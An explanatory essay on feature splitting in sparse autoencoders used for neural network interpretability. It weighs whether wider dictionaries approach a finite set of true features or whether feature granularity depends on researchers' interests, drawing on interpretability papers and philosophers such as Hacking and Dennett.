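# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: a finite set of true features, or features relative to interests?

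## What is feature splitting, and why does it need interpreting?

One common way to study an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind language models and image classifiers, is to describe its internal activity with a learned list of components. The researcher chooses the list's length in advance. When the list is longer, several narrower components often replace one that covered a broad category. This pattern is called feature splitting.

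Feature splitting is easy to produce but hard to interpret. The longer list of features may capture distinctions that the network makes and the shorter list merged. Or it may divide more finely something that has no natural divisions, in which case the right length depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the lists are made.

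### From neurons to directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. An image model has one for each small patch of the picture. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the simplest way to try to understand the network would be to find out what each neuron stands for.

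The plan fails because many neurons do not stand for any one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that was active on Korean text, academic citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. On this account, the network's features, meaning the things the network itself represents or uses, need not correspond to individual neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting those directions overlap slightly.

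*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a network that has to represent three colours with only two numbers. The colours can be drawn as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, the activation vector is the red arrow, and a readout along that arrow gives 1. Readouts along green and blue give −0.5, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes them, so the network can represent any one colour at a time without error. When red and green appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1 because their arrows point partly against each other. Researchers call this interference.

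Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely collide. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks with five features to store and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

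If real language models do the same, a layer of 512 neurons could hold far more than 512 features, and finding them would mean finding their directions. Elhage and colleagues knew which features to look for because they had built them into the data. No one has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers have to estimate its features from its activations or weights, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

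### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for making that estimate. It rests on the assumption that every activation vector x is close to a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a fixed baseline vector, the unit vector d_i is the direction of entry i, and f_i(x) ≥ 0 is how strongly that entry is present in x. Each entry is a latent, and the whole list is the dictionary.

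An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder first subtracts the baseline from x. For each latent, it then computes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, adds that latent's offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. On any given input, most latents are zero, and the few that are not are the active latents. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active latent's direction by that latent's strength, summing the products and adding the baseline.

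Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = squared error + λ × sparsity penalty

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt vector lies from the original. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 8 billion activation vectors, using the sum of all the strengths f_i(x) as the sparsity penalty. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways, and the reconstruction error alone does not favor those that use few latents. The researcher sets λ, and a larger λ leads to fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction.

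Ideally, training would penalize the number of active latents rather than their summed strength. But the count changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so the sum serves as an approximation, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input.

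This loss does not measure how the network later uses the activation vector. A latent survives training if it helps reconstruct these vectors while keeping the sparsity penalty low. A separate experiment is needed to test whether later parts of the network use the latent's direction.

### Width, L0, and why a latent is not yet a feature

The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, which is the number of entries in it. Bricken and colleagues worked with a network that had a single layer of 512 neurons, and they trained dictionaries for that layer with widths from 512 to 131,072.

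An SAE's width is the total number of latents in its dictionary, while its L0 is the average number active on one input. Width can grow much faster than L0. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different widths on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, width rose from 768 to 98,304, a factor of 128, while L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9 latents per token and reconstruction error fell by more than half.

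If L0 stays roughly level as width grows, the average latent must be active on a smaller share of tokens, whatever the network contains. About one latent in 22 is active on a typical token in the narrowest of these SAEs, compared with about one in 2,200 in the widest. Latents could become rarer because broad ones split, or because the added latents represent rare subjects that the narrow dictionary missed entirely.

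"Latent" and "feature" also mean different things, though the literature does not always separate them. Bricken and colleagues call the entries of their dictionaries "features". Leask and colleagues reserve "latent" for an entry that the SAE has learned, which matters because a latent may not match a feature of the network. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were never active on 100 million examples. Another 292 were active less than once in a million and had other odd properties. Together, the two groups made up about 11 per cent of the dictionary. The researchers concluded that latents of the second type were probably a by-product of SAE training and uninformative about the network.

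Other latents in the same dictionary passed a much harder test. One was active almost only on Arabic script. When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activation vector, the network got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This effect is good evidence that the latent corresponds to something the network uses, as its presence in the dictionary alone would not be.

The established name "feature splitting" is a little unfortunate, because researchers observe only latents splitting. They disagree about whether the resulting latents correspond to features of the network.

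### Two examples of splitting

Base64 encodes arbitrary computer data, such as an image, using 64 ordinary characters (letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash). Base64 strings look like gibberish and are common in internet text. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in the dictionary of width 512, and it seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string.

At width 4,096, three latents together covered the same base64 strings. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two raised the probability of largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent did much less to raise the probability of further digits. The researchers traced this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits, so a token consisting of a single digit is never followed by a token that starts with another. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the network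 predict the next token.

The third latent had no obvious rule. One clue was that it was especially active on the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings that activated the latent most and found stretches of ASCII text. The strongest examples for the letter latent and the digit latent contained no such text. So the third latent picked out base64 strings that encode readable text, a category that hardly anyone would have thought to look for. At width 16,384, the number of base64 latents rose again, from three to many more.

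In the other example, one latent at width 512 was active chiefly on "the" in mathematical prose, and it made continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. At width 16,384 there were separate latents for different subjects. One for machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory did so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". These latents differ in the predictions they support as well as in the texts that activate them, which is some reason to think that the network treats the cases differently. But splitting can go a long way. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that were active mainly on "the" in different contexts, which the researchers said they had not expected.

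Sometimes the broad latent looks suspicious. Some latents in the narrow dictionaries were active on every occurrence of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word, and on nothing else. Bricken and colleagues could see no reason for the network to use capacity in this layer on such a feature, because simpler statistics about which token follows which would have had the same effect. In wider dictionaries they found many P latents, each with its own context and its own effect on the output, and they took the single P latent to be a blend of these.

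Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary width both split and merged to form the latents at the next, so a single specific latent could have several broader ancestors. To trace descent across widths, they compared the activity of two latents twice, once on the tokens where the first was active and once on the tokens where the second was. They linked the two latents if the higher of the two similarity scores exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to give a diagram small enough to read, and another choice would have given somewhat different links. Still, the merging makes it harder to treat a wide dictionary as the narrow one with its entries subdivided.

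### Two readings

According to Shi and colleagues, narrower latents could reflect structure in the model, or they could lower the SAE's loss without recovering any additional features. There is also an underlying disagreement about what a wider dictionary could be getting closer to.

On the finite-set reading, the network has a fixed, finite set of features that does not depend on which dictionary is used to find them. A narrow dictionary merges some of these features, and wider ones separate more of them, as a better telescope separates one smudge of light into several stars. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something like this when they wrote of the "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return.

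On the interest-relative reading, the right level of detail depends on one's purpose. One base64 latent is the right number for someone asking whether the network recognises encoded data, and three may be right for someone studying how it predicts the next character. There is no further fact about which of them has the features right. Leask and colleagues similarly give the practical advice to choose the width that suits the task, though they leave open whether another method might find a unique list of features.

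The difference matters most to people who want to count or list all of a network's features. Elhage and colleagues hoped to use a full list to support safety claims of the form "no feature of this kind takes part in that computation", which require a list with nothing missing. If the finite-set reading is correct, such a list exists, and a dictionary that falls short of it is incomplete in a way that more width or better training might repair. If the interest-relative reading is correct, there is no complete list to find. A claim about "all the features" would have to state the grain at which it holds, and it would not automatically hold at another. Even the number of base64 features in the one-layer network would depend on what the count was for. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, on some versions of the theory of superposition, the search for the correct number of features may not be a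 well-posed problem.

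## What does it mean to say there is a finite set of true features?

Bricken and colleagues stated the finite-set reading most clearly, in a conjecture about their one-layer network. They supposed that dictionary learning with no limit on the dictionary's size would return "some idealized set of features". Many of these true features would form tight clusters, with only slightly different directions. A dictionary with too few entries to give each feature its own latent would represent roughly the same features, but less specifically.

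On this account, the clusters arise because features that support similar next-token predictions should have similar effects on the neurons, and therefore similar directions. After a full stop, for example, the next token usually begins with a space and a capital letter whatever the subject, so features for full stops in different contexts would have much in common. Earlier work on toy networks had suggested instead that features push each other apart and end up roughly evenly spaced.

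If the conjecture holds, choosing the wrong width is a fairly small mistake. A narrow dictionary gives a usable summary, and a researcher who wants more detail can train a wider one. Bricken and colleagues called this failing gracefully. But they left open whether there is a correct number of features, and whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

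### Four claims in one

The conjecture implies at least four claims. The set of features is finite. The network determines which features are in the set, so two researchers who study the same network with different texts are looking for the same set. The set does not depend on the SAE's settings, such as the sparsity penalty or the random starting values. And wider dictionaries come closer to the set.

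Some of these claims could be true and others false. Suppose a network has exactly 10,000 features, but the sparsity penalty means an SAE gets a lower loss by using a latent for a common pair of features than for a rare single one. The set of features would be finite and fixed, but a wider dictionary might use its extra latents for pairs and get no closer to that set. Or suppose dictionaries settle on a stable list as they grow, but the list changes with λ. Wider dictionaries would then converge, but the list they converged on would depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

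A stable list of features might also describe the texts better than the network. An SAE learns from activation vectors, which carry regularities of the text that produced them, whether or not the network uses those regularities. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility and tested for it by checking how their latents affected the network's output.

### Why finiteness alone says little

In one sense the set of features must be finite, because computers store activations with limited precision. At 16 bits per number, a layer of 512 neurons has at most 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. Any way of sorting those states into categories uses a finite number of categories, even if each state gets its own. We therefore cannot use finiteness to distinguish a network with a great many similar features from one with a single feature that varies continuously.

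The number of possible inputs is finite too. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^300 different passages of 64 tokens. A list of features that long would be useless, and nobody who believes in a finite set of true features means one that large.

Proponents of a finite set of true features mean a list much shorter than the list of possible inputs, whose members combine. If a network had 3,200 features and 20 were active at a time, there would be about 5 × 10^51 possible combinations, before counting differences in strength. Finding those 3,200 features would be a real discovery because they would account for an enormous number of states. The finite-set claim is therefore substantive only if the set is far smaller than the set of possible inputs and the same features recur across many of them. Nobody has said exactly how much smaller it must be.

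### When does finer detail count as found?

Telescopes and microscopes can produce detail of their own, so the comparison with them does not show that splitting is an improvement in resolution. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, recounts that as late as the 1860s there were serious debates about whether certain globules belonged to living matter or to the microscope, and that they turned out to be artifacts. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of histology, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, which Hacking considers sensible given the lenses of the time.

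The chapter develops an argument from his 1981 article "Do We See Through a Microscope?" and distinguishes magnification from resolution, which the telescope comparison conflates. Magnification makes an image larger, whether or not the image contains more detail. Resolution is the ability to show two nearby points as separate. Width is like magnification in that a researcher can always increase it and will usually get more latents. The extra latents resolve something only if the network contains the differences they mark.

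Hacking's main example is the small dots that electron microscopes show in blood platelets. Biologists called them dense bodies, which meant only that they showed up under the electron beam without staining. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. The test compared electron microscope pictures of platelet slices with fluorescence microscope pictures taken after staining. The slices sat on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so a researcher could find the same spot under both microscopes. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same pattern of artifacts. This argument was convincing even though it didn't depend on knowing what the dots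 were.

Support for the finite-set reading would require a test of SAE features similar to Skaer's. A method that arrived at the same divisions without any sparsity penalty, perhaps by working from the network's weights or outputs, would be closer to that test than a comparison of two SAEs of different widths. The two SAEs minimise the same kind of loss on the same kind of data, so an artifact of the loss could appear in both. Repeated runs with new starting values have the same limitation, although whether they agree is informative in other ways.

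Bricken and colleagues found that their SAE's latents for "the" in different technical subjects made different words more likely. This is some evidence that the division belongs to the network, because the SAE never saw the network's predictions during training. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because if any cloud of activation vectors is split at an arbitrary place, the two halves will usually have different averages. In a one-layer network, different averages lead almost directly to different predictions. To show that a division belongs to the network, a researcher would also need to find something like few cases near the boundary or an abrupt change in the output across it.

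Hacking stresses intervening as well as observing. Biologists believe in a part of a cell partly because they can inject fluid into it and watch what happens. The equivalent for an SAE is to change a latent's strength and run the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues held their Arabic latent at its highest observed value while the network continued a list of numbers, to check that the latent's effect on the output fitted their interpretation. To settle a question about splitting, though, experimenters have to intervene on the narrow latents one at a time and find effects that they would not have predicted from the broad latent.

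A later reply to Hacking's chapter, *Experience generalized*, argues that human sight is a poor standard for instruments, and that their authority comes from an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed. The strength of a latent has such a connection, since the encoder computes it directly from the activation vector. But the set of latents comes from minimising a loss over billions of vectors, and this is where the SAE could introduce divisions of its own.

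### Dictionaries trained on known features

The metal grid also provides a way to test the microscope. Its makers draw it large, in ink, and then shrink it photographically, so we know what it should look like when magnified. If the microscope shows the grid's letters correctly, we have some reason to trust it. Researchers can test an SAE in much the same way, using artificial activation vectors made from features they chose.

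Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a demanding version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data. They scored the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.

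When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. For one of these, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8, though its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variance. In a more realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. All four captured about 71 per cent of the variance, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

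These results count against the claim that SAEs find the true set of features, but not against the existence of such a set, since the experimenters planted one. They also leave splitting largely untested, because the planted directions were random and independent, without the tight clusters of the conjecture, and the dictionary never had more latents than there were planted features. The most useful variation would be to double the dictionary's width and see what the surplus latents do. If they stay inactive, splitting in real networks is better evidence of real distinctions. If they divide up planted features that have no parts, an SAE can produce splitting on its own. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, includes a suitable measure, which matches each latent to the planted feature it most resembles and divides the number of different features matched by the number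 of latents. The score falls when several latents track the same feature.

Other work with planted features suggests that recovering them depends heavily on the conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and experiment that SAEs generally recover the full set only when the true features are extremely sparse. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but each sample combined only three of them. Nobody can directly check whether real networks are closer to three features per token or to several hundred.

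Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, and the results make it harder to use ordinary quality scores as a substitute for a grid. They trained SAEs in which part of the dictionary or encoder stayed at or near its random starting values. On a test of how easily an automated system could explain the latents, these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of whether changing latents had the intended effect on the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In one variant, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. The scores therefore don't establish that trained dictionaries are no better than noise, but they do mean that a latent can be easy to explain, and can have sensible effects when changed,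 without being one of the network's own units.

### What would an unlimited dictionary return?

The conjecture has a more basic problem, which concerns the idea of an unlimited dictionary. Suppose a researcher has N activation vectors and a dictionary with room for N latents. She can give every vector x_i a latent of its own, with this direction and strength:

d_i = (x_i − b) / ‖x_i − b‖,  f_i(x_i) = ‖x_i − b‖

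Here ‖ ‖ stands for length and b is the baseline. If only latent i is active on x_i, the decoder multiplies the direction by the strength and adds b, which gives exactly x_i. L0 is then 1, the lowest possible for exactly reconstructing any vector that differs from the baseline.

A penalty on summed strengths does not rule out this dictionary. The directions all have length 1, and no route between two points is shorter than a straight line, so any set of strengths that rebuilds x_i must add up to at least ‖x_i − b‖. The single latent's strength equals that minimum. This dictionary is only a list of the data, but no other dictionary can score better on the SAE's objective.

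In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) noted that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They added that their own SAEs, at infinite width, would already be optimal before training. If the directions are dense enough, one of them will lie next to any vector. Such a dictionary contains no information about the network, so a literally unlimited dictionary would not return the idealised set.

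One doubt about this argument is that a real encoder may not be able to keep all the other latents inactive. In a standard SAE, a latent is active on every vector on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to x_i alone only if such a boundary separates x_i from all the other vectors. If x_i is a short vector among longer ones, there may be no such boundary. Its latent will then also be active on some of its neighbours, and L0 will rise above 1.

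The doubt is correct for some data, but it isn't enough to defend the conjecture. If all the vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest. Gao and colleagues rescale their vectors to length 1 before passing them to the SAE, and keep only the k strongest latents for each vector. Suppose k is 1, the baseline is zero, and each latent's encoder weights point along its own vector. Then the latent for x_i has an activation of 1 on x_i and every other latent has a lower one, so only the latent for x_i is kept. For SAEs with vectors of unequal length and a simple cut-off at zero, the limit may not be one latent per vector, but there is still no reason to expect it to consist of true features.

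It is less clear how much this matters at ordinary widths. Bricken and colleagues had about 61,000 training vectors for each latent in their widest dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, or 2,500 tokens per latent. These dictionaries are even further from covering every possible direction. Placing a latent within a cosine similarity of 0.9 of each direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small would take more than 10^270 latents.

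Even so, the argument means that the fall in reconstruction error as dictionaries grow is not evidence that they are finding more of the true features. The error would fall anyway, because more latents give the SAE more ways to fit the same vector. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that it is not fair to compare errors across widths. The curve they fitted to their GPT-4 results does level off. With 32 active latents, it flattens at about 20 per cent of the error from always guessing the average vector. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain such a floor. But the error at unlimited width is zero, so the fitted curve must stop matching the actual error somewhere beyond the widths they tried.

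### Repairs and what they cost

A defender of the finite-set reading can drop the word "unlimited" and say that the true features are the ones that appear at some large but moderate width. This is reasonable only if something other than the researcher's preference determines that width. The obvious candidate is a plateau, a range of widths over which the dictionary stops changing and extra latents go unused. The defender is then predicting that a plateau exists, which could be false. Unused latents alone would not establish one, because they can result from training problems rather than a lack of further features to find. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could go dead during training, but changes to the starting values and the loss kept this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE.

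Another repair is to count the bits needed to store the dictionary as well as the bits needed to describe the data with it. With one latent per data point, describing a vector takes only about 33 bits, enough to pick one latent out of eight billion. But the dictionary then has to store eight billion directions and is about as large as the data, so it would do badly on a score that adds the two. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure like this, under which the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the SAE and the data. In practice the measure did not generally match their judgement of which latents were interpretable, and it could give better scores to dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once.

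Even in principle, the best width for an SAE can depend on how much text it has to describe. With more text, adding a latent for something rare becomes more worthwhile, because the latent is stored once and used more often. The best width also depends on how precisely the researcher wants to reconstruct each vector. If the network has a small fixed set of features, the best width should level off as the amount of text grows. If it keeps rising, the answer to how many features there are depends on how much data the researcher chose to collect.

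A more demanding repair counts a direction as a feature only if later parts of the network respond to it separately. A network is unlikely to have a separate response for each of eight billion vectors, so this requirement rules out the list of data points. Bricken and colleagues had a related concern when they chose SAEs over older, more powerful methods of dictionary learning, which they feared might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of the network, so the network can plausibly extract from its activations any feature that the encoder can.

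The standard loss does not measure use, so this repair leaves no guarantee that wider dictionaries approach the set. Effects also vary in size, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Bricken and colleagues compared two latents from separately trained networks that were both active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activity had a correlation of 0.98, and both predicted the full stop that comes next. But the correlation between their effects across the whole vocabulary was negative, because the effects on every other token looked like noise. Whether they are the same feature therefore depends on whether only the full stop counts or every token does. A clear gap between large and negligible effects would settle such cases. Without one, the researcher's threshold helps to determine the number of features, which is close to the interest-relative reading.

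### Which finite set?

People who believe in a finite set may have different sets in mind. In the original conjecture, the true features are the finest directions, so "the" in topology and "the" in gravitation would each be a feature, and the latent for "the" in mathematical prose would be a summary of them. This version keeps all four claims. The limit objection is also strongest against this version, because if more width is always better, one of the repairs is needed to determine when splitting has gone too far.

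The network may instead have a smaller set of basic components, and the finest latents may be combinations of them, such as "the" together with "topology". The network would still determine a finite set of true features. But wider dictionaries would not necessarily approach that set, since splitting past a certain point would replace the components with their combinations. Someone who holds this view can accept the limit objection fairly easily, but then needs a method other than adding width to find the components, and an account of what makes them basic.

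Finally, the true features could be a finite set of manifolds, meaning features whose values form a continuous curve or surface. Bricken and colleagues noted that some manifolds can't be uniquely described by a finite number of directions, and they wondered whether this might explain the continued splitting. A network could then have few true features even if the number of latents needed to cover them grew without limit. The finite-set reading would be correct for the manifolds, while the number of latents used to cover each one would be relative to interests.

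## What does it mean to say features are relative to interests?

The claim that features depend on a researcher's interests can mean at least three things, and one of them is compatible with a finite set of true features.

The mildest version of the claim is that the network has a fixed set of features, and a researcher's interests only determine which ones they study. For example, someone who wants to know how a model handles encoded data will look at its base64 latents and ignore the ones for Arabic script. Someone who believes in a finite set of true features can accept this selection claim in full.

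The grain claim, which is the usual form of the interest-relative reading, goes further. On this view, the network's activity has real structure that makes many descriptions of it wrong, but that structure doesn't determine how finely to divide it, so the choice has to depend on the researcher's purpose.

In the most radical version of this view, there are no features apart from interests. The network has weights and activation vectors, and "feature" is just a name for any grouping of them that somebody finds useful.

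Let S_p be the list of features that suits purpose p. According to the selection claim, every S_p is part of a single list F, which the network determines. The grain claim denies that there is any such F. An obvious objection to the grain claim is that we could pool all the lists S_p and call the result F. Its defender can reply that the pooled list might be so large that it is uninformative, or that the lists might contradict each other, so that no single description could include them all.

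### Dennett on real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that purposes can decide between descriptions. To examine whether beliefs are real or only useful fictions, he starts with a picture of five black bars, made of 900 black and white dots, some of which random noise has changed. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the instruction "ten black, then ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits if the list is short.

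Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and those patterns would have been there all along. He therefore does not need the radical version, although he thinks a pattern must be recognisable in principle by an observer.

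Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the bars and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him more work. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich. Dennett thinks the choice between a compact description with more error and a longer one with less depends on such things as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

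A researcher faces a similar choice between a narrow and a wide dictionary. The wide one is more accurate but much longer, and the researcher can't decide which to prefer from those two facts alone.

However, the bets support only the selection claim. Brown's pattern contains Jones's pattern and adds something to it, so a believer in the finite set can say that Brown has found a feature that Jones missed, and that Jones's shorter list takes less work to use.

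Another of Dennett's examples is a greater challenge to the idea of a finite set of true features. In it, Jones and Brown interpret a person called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes predict different actions. When they differ, each interpreter is sometimes right, and neither can find anything in the results that would improve his scheme. Dennett argues that there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Neither interpretation is a more detailed version of the other, and combining them would produce contradictions.

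For an SAE, the equivalent would be two dictionaries of similar size and accuracy that divide an activation vector differently into features and error, with no way to translate one into the other. Dennett gives a reason to think this is possible, but whether it happens in any real network is an empirical question.

Dennett also points out that similar bars can have different origins. For one set of pictures, his program printed sharp bars and added noise. For another, it scattered black dots in smooth humps around five centres, then sharpened the contrast by repeatedly choosing three neighbouring dots at random and giving them all the majority colour. The edges in the second set are artifacts of the sharpening, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this and describe both sets as bars. That may be good advice for someone who wants a compact summary, but a believer in the finite set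 also needs to know whether an SAE created the sharp divisions it reports, and a summary can be compact either way.

The grain claim doesn't justify every description, because some fail Dennett's test. Dennett considers a scheme that gives each possible picture its own name. There are 2^900 possible pictures, so a name can take 900 bits, and the scheme saves no bits. The dictionary with one latent for every activation vector fails for much the same reason.

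But people also see patterns too readily. The Santa Fe Institute quotes a warning about this from Millhouse, who builds on Dennett's account. His example is a team that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. Jones and Brown are partly protected from this kind of mistake because they bet on dots they haven't seen. An interpretation of a latent needs a similar test, on texts or effects that weren't used to form it.

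The radical version has trouble explaining why some patterns lead to successful predictions. Dennett makes this point about astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns. People have become rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. Researchers' interests may explain why Bricken and colleagues looked for an Arabic latent, but not why the network got worse at predicting Arabic characters when the latent was removed.

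### Vantage points and cross-cutting kinds

Perspectivists in the philosophy of science start from the position of the knower. Michela Massimi, in *Perspectivism* (2017), describes the version that Ronald Giere defended in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). Giere compares scientific instruments with colour vision. The colour we see depends on the surface, the light and our retinas, and a measurement similarly depends on the apparatus and the thing measured. He extends the comparison to models and theories, and concludes that claims to truth are always relative to a perspective.

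SAEs fit the first part of this account well. Bricken and colleagues saw different numbers of base64 latents when they changed only the SAE's width and kept the network the same, so the number depended partly on the instrument.

Massimi argues that even if people can study nature only with particular instruments and theories, at a particular time, it does not follow that the facts vary with the instruments. She presents perspectivism as a view about knowledge and explicitly denies that it makes natural kinds relative to perspectives. Despite its name, her view is therefore compatible with a finite set of true features.

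She also reports the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty's reply that facts which seem to depend on a perspective may be ordinary facts about how a thing behaves under different conditions. By this reasoning, it is an ordinary fact about this network that it yields one base64 latent under one training procedure and three under another. The reply counts against Giere's conclusion, but it leaves open which of the two results, if either, gives the network's features.

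Two examples in Massimi's chapter distinguish a difference in grain from a conflict. Hydrodynamics treats the viscosity of water as a basic property, while statistical mechanics derives it from the average motion of molecules. These descriptions differ in grain, but a physicist can recover facts about viscosity from the molecular account, so both can belong to one true description. Nuclear physics, by contrast, has about thirty models that, according to Margaret Morrison, are inconsistent with each other, so physicists can't simply combine them. Yet Morrison regards the inconsistency as an unsolved scientific problem, and a conflict between two dictionaries might likewise mean only that researchers don't yet understand the network.

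Massimi's later book, *Perspectival Realism* (2022), is closer to the grain claim. It defines natural kinds as "historically identified and open-ended groupings of modally robust phenomena". Robust phenomena are roughly those that would hold across a range of conditions. A comparable view of networks would treat the effects of changing a latent as robust facts and the list of features as open-ended.

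John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" is the best case for thinking that several classifications can be equally good. As Massimi describes it, the same plant can belong to different, cross-cutting groups, such as the gardener's lilies and the botanist's. Each classification picks out real similarities, and neither has to replace the other. Massimi reads Dupré as a realist about individual plants but not about higher groups such as the lily family. Applied to networks, this would mean that there are facts about every activation vector and what the network does with it, and several good ways of sorting those facts into features. The grain claim is most plausible in this form because it doesn't require doubting that what the network does is real. But the gardener's and botanist's classifications don't contradict each other, so one list could still include both groups of lilies.

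### Is "dog" a simple concept?

Interpretability researchers often look for "monosemantic" latents, which each stand for one simple thing. Sceptics in the field ask what makes a thing simple. "Dog" could be a compound of greyhound, poodle and all the other breeds, or "greyhound" could be a compound of "dog" and a certain build. A network might have a feature for each breed, or one dog feature that varies. If there is no natural way to divide the world into simple concepts, it is odd to expect a network to contain one latent for each one.

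This is a good argument against expecting the list of features to match the words of English. It doesn't show that the network lacks a definite list, because facts about the network could determine the list even if English doesn't. If some later parts of the network respond to all dogs in the same way, and others respond only to greyhounds, then "dog" and "greyhound" are both features of the network, whichever we think of as simple.

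The sceptic can reply that a latent's role may differ from one part of the network to another. A latent that is active only on plural nouns in legal texts might, in the computation that makes a verb agree with its noun, only signal a plural. A researcher explaining agreement would group it with every other latent for plurals, while one explaining legal vocabulary would keep it separate. Both groupings would fit the network, and the choice between them would depend on the question. This is a much better argument for the grain claim than the one from English words, though it depends on how often real latents behave like this.

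### Does choosing the width by task settle it?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They ran experiments that moved latents between dictionaries and broke latents into parts, and concluded that no single width gives an SAE all three properties. They describe the choice of width as subjective, so they advise researchers to fit it to the task.

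The advice is sensible, but it does not establish that features are relative to interests. Biologists use low magnification for tissue and high magnification for the parts of a cell, but they don't conclude that cells exist only relative to a purpose. A researcher who believed in a finite set of features could also choose widths to suit the purpose, especially if every available SAE gave a distorted picture of that set.

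Leask and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out canonical units, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their methods also do not determine which width suits a given task, so a researcher has to try different widths.

Their definition is also stricter than the finite-set reading needs. A list that contains both "dog" and "greyhound" might be unique and complete without being atomic, since "greyhound" includes "dog". The list would not be canonical, but the network could still determine exactly what was on it. The advice would support the grain claim only if someone showed that different purposes need different dictionaries even after researchers remove the distortions that come from training.

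### Could the true set contain several levels?

Defenders of a finite set of true features can include both general and specific features in the set, and say it was a mistake to expect all true features to be equally specific. On this view, "dog" and "greyhound" are both true features, as are "base64" and "digits in base64". A narrow dictionary finds some of the general features, and a wide one finds more of the specific ones.

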